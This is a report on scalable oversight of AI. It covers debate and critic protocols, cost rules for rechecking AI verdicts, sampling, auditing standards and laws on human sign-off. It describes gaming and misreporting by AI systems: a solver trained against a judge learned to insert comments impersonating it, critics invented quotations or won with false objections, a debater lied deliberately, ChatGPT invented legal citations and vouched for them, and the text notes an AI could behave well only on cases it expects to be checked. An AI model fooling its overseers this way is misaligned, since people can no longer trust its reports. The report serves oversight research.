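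Debate can also help with a verdict such as "no invoice was paid twice", which has no short proof. An opponent who knows of a duplicate can name the invoice and show the judge both payments. If a capable opponent stands to win by finding a duplicate, has searched hard for one and still doesn't name one, that is some evidence that there isn't one.

Irving and his co-authors showed that, with perfect debaters, this kind of narrowing could settle the same questions as interactive proofs with a single prover. But perfect debaters may need an infeasible amount of computing power. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), describes later work on "doubly-efficient" debate, in which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computing power, however much its opponent has.

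### Flaws that nobody can find

Halving the invoices works because the second AI can calculate every total and so identify which half is wrong. But in an obfuscated argument, the conclusion is false and neither debater can locate the false step.

Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a million ranges and states for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of those statements is false. The opponent can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. If the opponent has to guess which statement is false, it has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so the judge will usually see it challenge a statement that turns out to be true.

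The judge could run the quick test herself for this question, but she may have no such test for a long argument about whether a drug is safe. An honest argument and an obfuscated one might then look the same to her, because the opponent fails to point to a mistake in either.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a reply in 2025. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, as before. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. In the example, the estimator could give each range a one-in-a-million chance of containing the factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

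The guarantee for this method assumes stability, which means that an honest prover has an argument whose conclusion would stay the same if the estimates were slightly off. The argument about the million ranges isn't stable, because the number is prime if every statement is certainly true and composite if each has a one-in-a-million chance of being false. Even an honest prover defending a real prime would need a better argument, such as the short certificates for primes that Pratt discovered. It is unclear how many of the questions people want AI to answer have stable arguments.

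The method also assumes that neither AI has vastly more computing power than the other, and that the judge answers the small questions at the end correctly. A safety argument based on debate also requires that training find good strategies, since an honest strategy that wins in theory doesn't help if the AI never learns it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), cites theoretical work showing that systematic mistakes by the judge could let a dishonest debater win.

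Experiments have tested little of this theory. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their judges read the whole debate, whereas in the original proposal the judge settles only one part. More rounds should help if debaters use them to narrow the dispute, but Khan's AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three.

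In theory, a judge can also rule against a debater as soon as she catches a false statement. Michael and colleagues did not tell their judges to do this, because debaters arguing for the right answer make mistakes too. At least one of these debaters lied on purpose, thinking it would help the right answer win.

### Judges with the same evidence as the debaters

Three studies from 2026 do not hide evidence from the judge and rely instead on differences in knowledge or ability. In experiments that Carro and colleagues published in October, people judged pairs of statements about little-known technologies. For instance, they decided whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or had only supported early research. Each person chose a statement, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

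The five experiments had 507 human judges in total. In the main debate experiment, 38 of 92 judges (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards. In the consultancy experiment, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is modest. The judges started below 50%, partly because the researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about each technology. Guessing at random after reading the debate would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. With 92 people, 57.6% isn't clearly better than that, and the nine-point gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. Majority votes by small groups of judges did better, with accuracy rising from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% afterwards.

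Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The larger models had probably already learned most of the facts.

In May, Elasky and colleagues tested debate as a source of reward labels, the ratings of answers used to train a model. One AI solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker judge, which could see the problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the AI defended its solution with no critic.

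The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models they tested. In those pairs, false acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judges rejected hardly any more correct solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no clear difference. The researchers point to two conditions that held only in the successful pairs:

- The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.
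- The judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the unsuccessful pairs, judges checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken, and treated its opinion as testimony.

An objection is easy to check when it includes a certificate, such as an input on which the program fails. A single critique brought nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because five pairs are too few to separate the two conditions from general differences in ability.

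Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that debaters shouldn't be opponents at all. In their July study, two AIs that had given different answers looked for the point on which their disagreement turned. Each could then keep its answer or adopt the other's. The researchers used 620 difficult exam questions on which exactly one of the two AIs had been right. Weak AI judges reached these averages:

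| What the judge had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate between the two AIs | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each AI, with no exchange | 57.0% |
| A discussion aimed at resolving the disagreement | 62.1% |

The judges contributed almost nothing to the 62.1%. The AIs reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and when they did, the judge whose decisions the researchers analysed adopted their answer, right or wrong, in 605 of 607 cases. Always choosing the answer of the better AI in each pair, without any discussion or judge, would have been right 64.6% of the time.

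Agreement reached this way is also much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent checkers, because each AI has read the other's arguments. Before the discussion, their disagreement showed the judge that at least one of them was wrong, and that warning is lost once they agree. Jiang and colleagues call a shared wrong answer an "agreement trap". Their method assumes that both AIs are trying to find the truth, and it helped only weak judges. With stronger ones, debate did about three points better.

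With debate, the judges were right 49.2% of the time, no better than tossing a coin between the two AIs' answers. They did better when the AIs argued separately, so having the AIs attack each other's answers seems to have made the task harder for these weak judges.

### Training AIs to convince a judge

In all of these experiments, the debaters were instructed, but not trained, to persuade the judge. An AI trained on a judge's approval may learn whatever wins approval, including ways to make wrong answers convincing. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human ratings could reward answers that were convincing but factually wrong.

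Khan and colleagues saw a similar effect without any training, by selecting the most persuasive of several arguments. The more persuasive they made a consultant, the less accurate its judges became, because selection improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones. With two debaters, however, more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more from selection. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found only a small effect of this kind across their wider range of questions.

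*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports an early attempt to actually train debaters, again with a text hidden from the judge. On hard questions, judges were right 65.7% of the time after a debate and 56.7% after hearing one consultant. When they heard one consultant for each answer, with no exchange between the two, they were right 62.0% of the time. Hearing both sides therefore accounted for more of the advantage of debate than the debaters' replies to each other.

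In a 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic can stop an AI from learning to fool its judge. They trained a Gemini model, the solver, on competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers had an answer key but used it only for measurement.

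When the solver was trained without a critic, its accuracy improved at first and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge, for example to suggest that the judge was already convinced. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

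With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, only slightly higher than the 72.6% reached without a critic. Training on the answer key itself reached 77.3%. The lasting accuracy may be more valuable than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

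The critic had as much incentive as the solver to fool the judge. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, even though the judge could see the solution. Letting the solver reply made the weak judge more reliable, which is some evidence that extra rounds can help after training. In a separate 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, also on mathematics, solvers became more accurate but critics learned to win with false objections.

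Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. They limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which kept the contest balanced, but such a limit leaves an honest critic little room to explain a subtle mistake. Training critics to be honest also seems hard. When the researchers used the answer key to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong, the critic improved only slowly.

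## How should checks be allocated when not everything can be redone?

The manager with the 400 invoices can't redo all of the AI's investigations, so she has to choose which verdicts to reinvestigate. Her choice should depend on how often the AI is wrong, how many more errors reinvestigation would catch than a review, and how much harm a missed error does.

### When reinvestigation is worth the extra cost

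Let *p* be the chance that the AI's verdict is wrong. A review catches a share *a* of wrong verdicts, and reinvestigation catches a larger share *b*. Each wrong verdict that gets through does harm *H*, and reinvestigation costs *C* more than a review. A simple rule follows:

1. After a review, the expected harm from a missed error is *p*(1 − *a*)*H*.
2. After a reinvestigation, it is *p*(1 − *b*)*H*.
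3. Reinvestigation therefore prevents expected harm of *p*(*b* − *a*)*H*. It is worth doing if

*p* × (*b* − *a*) × *H* > *C*

Suppose the AI is wrong 4% of the time, a review catches 30% of its errors, and reinvestigation catches 80%. Compared with review, reinvestigation reduces the expected harm by 0.04 × 0.5 × *H*, or 0.02*H*, where *H* is the harm from a missed error. Reinvestigation is therefore worthwhile when *H* is more than 50 times the cost of the extra work. If that work takes an hour of the manager's time, worth £40, she should redo the investigation when a missed error would cost more than £2,000. If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time, the threshold would be £8,000.

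A high error rate doesn't by itself justify redoing the investigation. If the AI supplies a certificate, such as the factors of a number, a review catches nearly every error, so *b* − *a* is close to zero and redoing the work wastes effort, however unreliable the AI is.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a simpler version of this rule on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked AI-written briefs that gave three financial figures for each of three companies. Its instructions set the time for each lookup at 3 minutes and the time lost to each error it let through at 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile when the stated error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewer checked more when told to expect more errors, but it too rarely checked only some of the figures.

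Partial checks are often the best option because checking tends to catch the most errors in the first few minutes. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes this in its model, in which early checks catch obvious errors and deeper checks, such as recomputing a result, take more and more effort. The manager should therefore apply the rule to each step separately. Suppose that opening the ledger takes 10 minutes and raises the share of errors caught from 30% to 60%, while a full search takes another 50 minutes and raises it to 80%. At a 4% error rate, the first step is worthwhile if a missed error would lose more than about 14 hours of work, and the second only if it would lose more than about 104 hours. If an error would lose 60 hours, a manager applying the rule to a single choice between review and full reinvestigation would reinvestigate, but she would do better to open the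 ledger and stop there.

### The right answers that a check spoils

Checkers also reject some correct verdicts. Suppose a review rejects a share *f* of them, reinvestigation rejects a share *g*, and each false alarm costs *A*. The rule becomes:

*p*(*b* − *a*)*H* > *C* + (1 − *p*)(*g* − *f*)*A*

The threshold in the earlier example rises from 50 to about 64 times the extra cost if a review rejects 2% of correct verdicts, reinvestigation rejects 5%, and a false alarm costs ten times as much as the extra work. The threshold falls if reinvestigation raises fewer false alarms than a review. OpenAI's formula for worthwhile review comments also subtracts the expected cost of false alarms.

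The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after the checker objects. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for auditors of companies listed in the US. According to its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, auditors who wrongly suspect a serious misstatement will ordinarily do more work and reach the right conclusion, so the mistake mainly wastes time. But if the checker's answer automatically replaces the original, a false alarm turns a right answer into a wrong one.

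Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, measured a reviewer's value in that second situation as the number of errors it repairs minus the number of correct answers it spoils. They compared two AI models as reviewers of another model's answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The first model, Haiku 5.5, had answered 786 correctly:

| | Haiku 4.5 as reviewer | GPT-5.4-mini as reviewer |
|---|---|---|
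| Correct when answering alone | 803 | 803 |
| Errors repaired | 98 | 93 |
| Correct answers spoiled | 122 | 66 |
| Correct after review | 762 | 813 |

Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini were equally good at answering the questions themselves, and Haiku repaired slightly more errors. But Haiku's reviews made the answers worse overall, while GPT-5.4-mini's improved them. A company that chose its reviewer by test scores or errors repaired would have missed this difference.

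Requiring evidence before a reviewer can overrule an answer is one way to protect correct answers. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, had two small AI models review proposals that were supposed to do the most good overall without breaking a firm constraint. When the reviewer's recommendation always took effect, each model replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. Ali then accepted a recommendation only if the reviewer supplied figures showing that the proposal broke the constraint and the replacement did not, and a program checked those figures. All 96 correct proposals survived, and the reviewers repaired as many violations as before.

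The stricter rule also blocked improvements to proposals that satisfied the constraint but weren't the best available. This made little difference in the first set of tasks, where the reviewers rarely found the best option. In a second set, about choosing public projects, the two reviewing models could have improved 51% and 87.5% of such proposals to the best option. Among project proposals that broke no constraint, the stricter rule gave better results only if more than 46% were already the best option for one model, or 68% for the other. So the more often the first AI is right, the stronger the case for requiring evidence from reviewers who overrule it.

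### Reinvestigating at random

To use the cost rule, the manager needs an estimate of how often the AI is wrong, which she can get by reinvestigating a random sample of its verdicts. Because the sample is random, she may also find errors that nobody suspected.

If a share *e* of a large set of verdicts is wrong, the chance that *n* random draws include no errors is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, this chance falls below 5% once *n* exceeds ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, which is just over 298. The manager therefore needs 299 draws for a 95% chance of drawing at least one error.

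A small set needs fewer. Suppose exactly four of the AI's verdicts on 400 invoices are wrong, which is also 1%. Each invoice she checks and finds correct leaves fewer places where the four errors could be. The chance that a sample of *n* invoices misses all of them is:

(400 − *n*)(399 − *n*)(398 − *n*)(397 − *n*) / (400 × 399 × 398 × 397)

This falls below 5% at *n* = 211. The number depends heavily on how many errors there are:

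| Errors among 400 invoices | Sample needed for a 95% chance of meeting at least one |
|---|---|
| 20 | 55 |
| 4 | 211 |
| 2 | 311 |
| 1 | 380 |

Random checks are therefore good at exposing an AI that is often wrong but bad at finding a single mistake. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) reports the same pattern in experiments on sets of claims with known errors. The checker learned least from a partial audit when a document was mostly correct with a few hidden errors, and even less as the document grew. The paper recommends checking more claims in longer documents or limiting how much the AI writes.

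An error in the sample is evidence about the invoices the manager didn't open. Under AS 2315, auditors project the errors in a sample onto the whole set. In the standard's example, an auditor checks every twentieth item, 50 out of 1,000, and finds $3,000 of overstatements, which projects to $60,000. The auditor also has to consider the cause, because an error that suggests fraud has wider implications than an accidental one.

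### What a clean sample leaves open

Suppose the manager reinvestigates 299 random verdicts from a large set and finds no errors. She can say with 95% confidence that the AI's error rate is below 1%, because a higher rate would produce an error-free sample of that size less than 5% of the time. For a sample of *n* verdicts with no errors, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. But a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 1,000 errors among 100,000 verdicts, and the sample doesn't show which ones they are.

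Confirming that an AI is very accurate takes a lot of work. To show in the same way that the error rate is below 0.1%, she would need 2,995 draws with no errors. *The Verification Tax* (2026) finds a similar problem with calibration, meaning whether an AI that reports 90% confidence is right 90% of the time. Calibration becomes harder to verify as errors become rarer, and an auditor can't avoid the work by asking another AI. The paper proves that no estimate made without the right answers is guaranteed to be even roughly accurate.

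The calculation also assumes that the manager recognises every error in her sample. If her reinvestigations catch only 80% of errors, she needs 373 clean draws instead of 299 to support the same conclusion. If she only reviews the AI's reports and catches 30%, she needs 998. Auditors call the risk of missing an error in a sampled case nonsampling risk. A larger sample doesn't help if the method can't detect the error at all.

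Sampling a list can't reveal what is missing from it. The PCAOB warns that auditors won't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, they can check whether each shipment in the shipping documents appears in the accounts.

A sample with no errors is much weaker evidence if the AI chose it. Even without intending to deceive, the AI might pick the invoices it found easiest, which it is least likely to have got wrong. Even if all 299 were correct, the calculation would not apply, because it assumes that every verdict had the same chance of selection. An AI that could predict which cases a person would check could also be careful with those and neglect the rest.

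The same limit applies when people choose cases for good reasons. The PCAOB's audit evidence standard, *AS 1105*, allows auditors to select items that are large, unusual or suspicious, but not to project the results onto the rest. Checking such items can find more errors per hour than random checks, just as Google DeepMind's raters were most useful on the claims where the AI was least confident. To learn about the remaining cases, the company also needs a random sample of them. The manager might open the 20 largest invoices and then a random sample of the other 380.

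### Choosing between reviewers with few checks

A company can often decide which of two procedures to use with far fewer reinvestigations than it would need to measure how accurate each one is. In Bui and Mai's study, each procedure either keeps an AI's original answer or replaces it with a particular reviewer's answer, and the company applies one procedure to a whole batch.

Their stopping rule is to count how far each rival could get ahead if every unchecked answer went its way. If no rival could finish ahead of the chosen procedure, further checks can't change the decision. They illustrate it with two reviewers who each answer four questions:

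| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | A | B | A | D |
| Reviewer 2 | A | C | B | D |

The reviewers agree on questions 1 and 4, so checking those can't show which reviewer is more accurate. Suppose the company investigates question 2 and finds that the answer is B. Reviewer 1 is now one ahead, and Reviewer 2 can gain at most one on question 3. Reviewer 1 will therefore at least tie, so the company can stop after a single check. If the answer to question 2 had been D, both would have been wrong, and the company would have needed to check question 3 as well.

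The company can also accept a procedure that falls slightly short of the best. Bui and Mai applied the rule to batches of 700 questions with four procedures to choose from, and stopped when one was certain to finish within seven correct answers of the best. Checking questions at random took 599 checks on average. Randomly checking only questions on which the procedures disagreed took 250, and starting with the questions on which the strongest remaining rivals could lose the most ground took 223. With hindsight, 145 well-chosen checks would have been enough.

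On new questions, the procedures chosen this way were right 79.7% of the time, compared with 76.8% when the researchers chose reviewers by how well they answered alone. In a second study, where a small model checked numerical reports, the two methods led to equally accurate procedures.

Sometimes the company has to pay for the reviews too. Suppose a review costs one unit, establishing the right answer costs four, and the reviewer agrees with the original verdict three times out of four. To compare the original verdict with the review on a single yes-or-no question, the company can buy the review first. If they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so they tie and no further check is necessary. The company pays to establish the right answer only if they disagree, so the expected cost is 1 + ¼ × 4 = 2 units, half the cost of establishing the right answer from the start.

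Finding the decisive evidence can require opening many more reviews than checking it does. Bui and Mai prove this with a case like the following. The original answers are 99 ahead of a reviewer's, and 100 yes-or-no questions remain on which nobody has seen the reviewer's answers. The reviewer can win only by correcting the original on all 100, so a single review that agrees with the original is a certificate that the reviewer can't win. If there is only one such review and the company doesn't know which it is, the company must open 50.5 reviews on average, or (*n* + 1)/2 for *n* questions, and no strategy can guarantee a lower average. An AI that had seen all the reviews could point to the right one, and the company could check it immediately.

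### Errors that nobody disputes

Bui and Mai also applied their method to 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore. For each report, a small AI model had calculated how far, on average, demand forecasts had been from actual demand. The researchers compared publishing the figure that the model quoted in its report with publishing the latest result of its calculations.

The reported and calculated figures differed in only five of the 48 reports, and both were wrong in all five. In one, the reported figure was 35.77 megawatts, the calculated figure was −99.36, and the correct figure was 40.34. Since the two procedures gave the same answer in the other 43 reports, these five checks, which used 280 records, proved that the procedures were tied over all 48.

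The researchers then recomputed all 48 reports from 2,688 records. Only 8 of the 43 figures on which the procedures agreed were right. Each procedure was right on 8 of the 48 reports overall, so a company that knew only that the procedures had tied might have published 40 wrong figures.

Checking disagreements is an efficient way to compare two checkers because the errors they share don't affect the comparison. But it misses those shared errors, so it is a poor way to find out whether either checker deserves trust. In Singapore, only 5 of the 40 wrong reports were among the disagreements. If the researchers had recomputed just two of the 43 agreed figures, chosen at random, they would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one wrong.

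Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, found many shared errors in a larger experiment. GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight set-ups. On 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label but the human coders gave a different one, though the human labels may contain mistakes too. These were about half of the questions on which the main set-up differed from the human coders, and a company that had a person check only the questions on which the set-ups disagreed would have missed them all. Leaving out the questions on which the set-ups disagreed raised the main set-up's measured accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, but only because it changed which questions were counted.

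If shared errors are common, unanimous verdicts may even be the best ones to check. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine AI agents that vote on an answer. In one version, each agent has a 20% chance of being wrong in most cases, but a 90% chance in the one case in ten where something misleads them all. The model's formulas imply that a 5–4 majority is wrong 21% of the time, a 6–3 majority 4%, and a unanimous vote 24%. The errors in close votes come mostly from ordinary mistakes that happen to coincide, while those in unanimous votes come from something misleading all the agents.

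Limited checks should go first to the cases where each one removes the most expected error. If a second checker has a 2% chance of being wrong on any case, those are the unanimous votes. But if whatever misled the nine agents always misleads the checker too, rechecking unanimous votes makes the results slightly worse, and the close votes should come first. The company needs to know what its checker has in common with the AI before it decides which cases to send.

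### How financial auditors divide the work

Auditors can't redo all of a company's bookkeeping, and their professional standards set out when they may rely on someone else's account of it. AS 1105 distinguishes several ways of obtaining evidence, three of which have close counterparts in checking an AI:

| Procedure | What the auditor does | Counterpart for the manager with 400 invoices |
|---|---|---|
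| Inquiry | Asks people who should know | Reads the AI's report and asks it questions |
| Inspection | Examines records and documents | Opens the invoices and ledger lines behind the verdict |
| Reperformance | Independently carries out a procedure that the company's staff originally performed | Searches the invoices for duplicates herself |

The PCAOB's *AS 2201* covers internal controls, which are a company's safeguards against errors in its accounts. It ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily provide. From least to most, they are inquiry, observation (watching the staff at work), inspection, and reperformance. Inquiry alone isn't enough for an auditor to conclude that a control works.

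AS 2201 doesn't require reperformance everywhere. Auditors need more evidence for riskier controls, where risk combines the chance that the control fails with the chance that its failure leads to a serious problem. Those correspond roughly to the error rate and the harm in the cost rule. Under the standard, auditors also generally need less evidence to conclude that a control doesn't work than to conclude that it does. Likewise, it generally takes less evidence to refute the verdict "no invoice was paid twice" than to confirm it.

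Companies often employ their own internal auditors, and outside auditors may use some of their work. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the conditions in *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013). Outside auditors must do more of the work themselves when:

- the work requires more judgement
- the risk of a serious misstatement is higher
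- the internal auditors are less competent
- the internal auditors' position in the company does less to protect their objectivity

High competence can't make up for a lack of objectivity, and vice versa. This matters for AI because test scores mostly measure competence. In the Google DeepMind training experiment, an AI became good at mathematics but also learned to write comments that fooled its judge. By the auditors' standard, its skill would not have justified relying on its work.

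Even when internal auditors meet both conditions, the outside auditor must reperform some of their work. If the internal auditors work under the outside auditor's direction, the outside auditor must trace some of their results back to the underlying evidence. In both cases, the outside auditor can't rely entirely on reading reports, however good the people who wrote them.

The standards assume that people or conventional computer programs did the work. AS 2201 generally treats automated controls as less risky than those that depend on a person, provided the company manages its computer systems well. That makes sense for a program that handles the same invoice the same way every time. But when Yorke ran the same GPT-4o set-up five times on the same questions, 5.4% of the questions received a different label at least once. An auditor who tested such a system once could not assume that it would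 give the same answer again.

The IAASB is revising its standards on audit evidence, partly because of new technology. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) are open for comment until 15 December 2026, and the board aims to issue final versions in the last quarter of 2027 (*Summary Work Plan 2024-2027*, 2026). The board is setting general principles instead of rules for particular technologies, so auditors will still have to judge how much of an AI's work to redo.

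## What do law and professional rules require of the person who signs off?

Auditing standards set out which work an auditor must redo. Laws on AI-assisted decisions are usually less specific. Most require a person to take part, but they differ on whether that person only has to sign, must be able to overrule the AI, must read the file, or must verify the result separately from a colleague.

| Rule | What it demands | Evidence the person must examine | Status in December 2026 |
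|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, US federal courts | A lawyer's signature, after a reasonable inquiry | Not listed | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers who can understand and overrule the AI | Not listed | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Separate verification of certain biometric matches by two people | Not listed | Applies from December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No significant decision by automated means alone, with exceptions | Not listed | In force |
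| California SB 1120 | A health professional's own decision on medical need | The doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and circumstances | In force since January 2025 |
| California SB 947 | A human who corroborates the system's output before a dismissal | The system's own data or other supporting information | Applies from July 2027 |
| Detroit police settlement | Independent evidence before a line-up or arrest | Evidence other than the face match | In force since 2024 |

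### Signatures on court filings

A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law and facts behind it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, Steven Schwartz did the legal research with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. When he asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, it answered yes. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading the cases. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after the other side questioned them.

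Schwartz checked whether the decisions existed, but only by asking the AI that had made the mistake. Searching a legal database would have settled the question in minutes.

Courts have since become more specific. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were invented. It fined him $10,000 and told lawyers to read and verify every citation themselves. The opposing lawyers had not noticed the inventions either, and the court refused to award them their fees. In June 2025, England's High Court dealt with a solicitor who had relied on his own client's research. Of the 45 citations in his case, 18 were to decisions that don't exist.

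Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of rulings that deal with AI-invented material. It had passed 500 entries by November 2025, many involving people without a lawyer.

Opening every cited case won't reveal a decision that the AI left out. That matters because, under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may not knowingly keep quiet about a binding decision that goes directly against her client if the other side has missed it. Under the association's 2024 opinion on generative AI, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task.

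### Authority to overrule

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws, and its rules on human oversight cover "high-risk" systems, including many that people use in hiring, education and credit. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do
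- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

Another provision, Article 26, makes the organisation using the system give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of this expressly gives the overseer access to the underlying evidence. A manager with these powers could reject an AI's report that "no invoice was paid twice", but she would have no reason to without seeing the invoices. A strict reading of "correctly interpret" might require that she have access to them, since she can't judge the output otherwise, but the article doesn't settle the point.

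These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

Authority can also be of little use if exercising it is risky. A doctor who overrides software and turns out to be wrong may have more to explain than one who followed it. California's legislature passed AB 2575, a bill on protecting clinicians who override decision software and on who is responsible when they don't. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

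### When a human decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, bars decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

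Under European regulators' guidance, a company cannot escape the ban by having an employee click "confirm". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency for her data. SCHUFA gave her the score but didn't tell her how it had weighed the factors behind it, and it argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

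The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the woman because it would not have made a decision, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The ruling depends on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The judgment sets no percentage above which reliance becomes too strong. The rate of agreement is also an imperfect test of reliance, because a loan officer who read every file carefully might still refuse nearly everyone with a low score if the scores were accurate. The judgment leaves some doubt about how it applies to a company whose own employee approves its own system's scores, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations.

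In the largest recent case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 because its software had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, reports that no human reviewed these deactivations, so the case doesn't show how much a reviewer would have had to do. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

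Regulators may soon test that, because they have chosen automated hiring decisions for joint enforcement in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*. Article 22 could also change. A proposed reform of the GDPR would have weakened it, but *The Digital Omnibus*, by the campaign group EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped that part. The reform was still under negotiation after the AI Act's amendment took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

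### Reading the patient's file

Health insurers in the US often refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary, and state laws commonly require a doctor to make that decision. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the insurer Cigna met this requirement with a system called PxDx. The system checked the test or procedure on each claim against a list of those Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't on the list, a Cigna doctor could sign the refusal in a batch with many others, without opening the patient's file.

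Internal records showed that doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes per claim.

PxDx followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. Cigna calls it a simple sorting technology, not AI, and said the reporting mischaracterised it. The company said PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures and that, because the review comes after treatment, no patient is denied care. Patients may still have to pay the bill. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over the system to go ahead.

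The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) requires more than a signature. An AI, algorithm or other software tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional with the relevant competence must make that decision by "reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where it applies, and the patient's individual circumstances. When an insurer refuses a request, it must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

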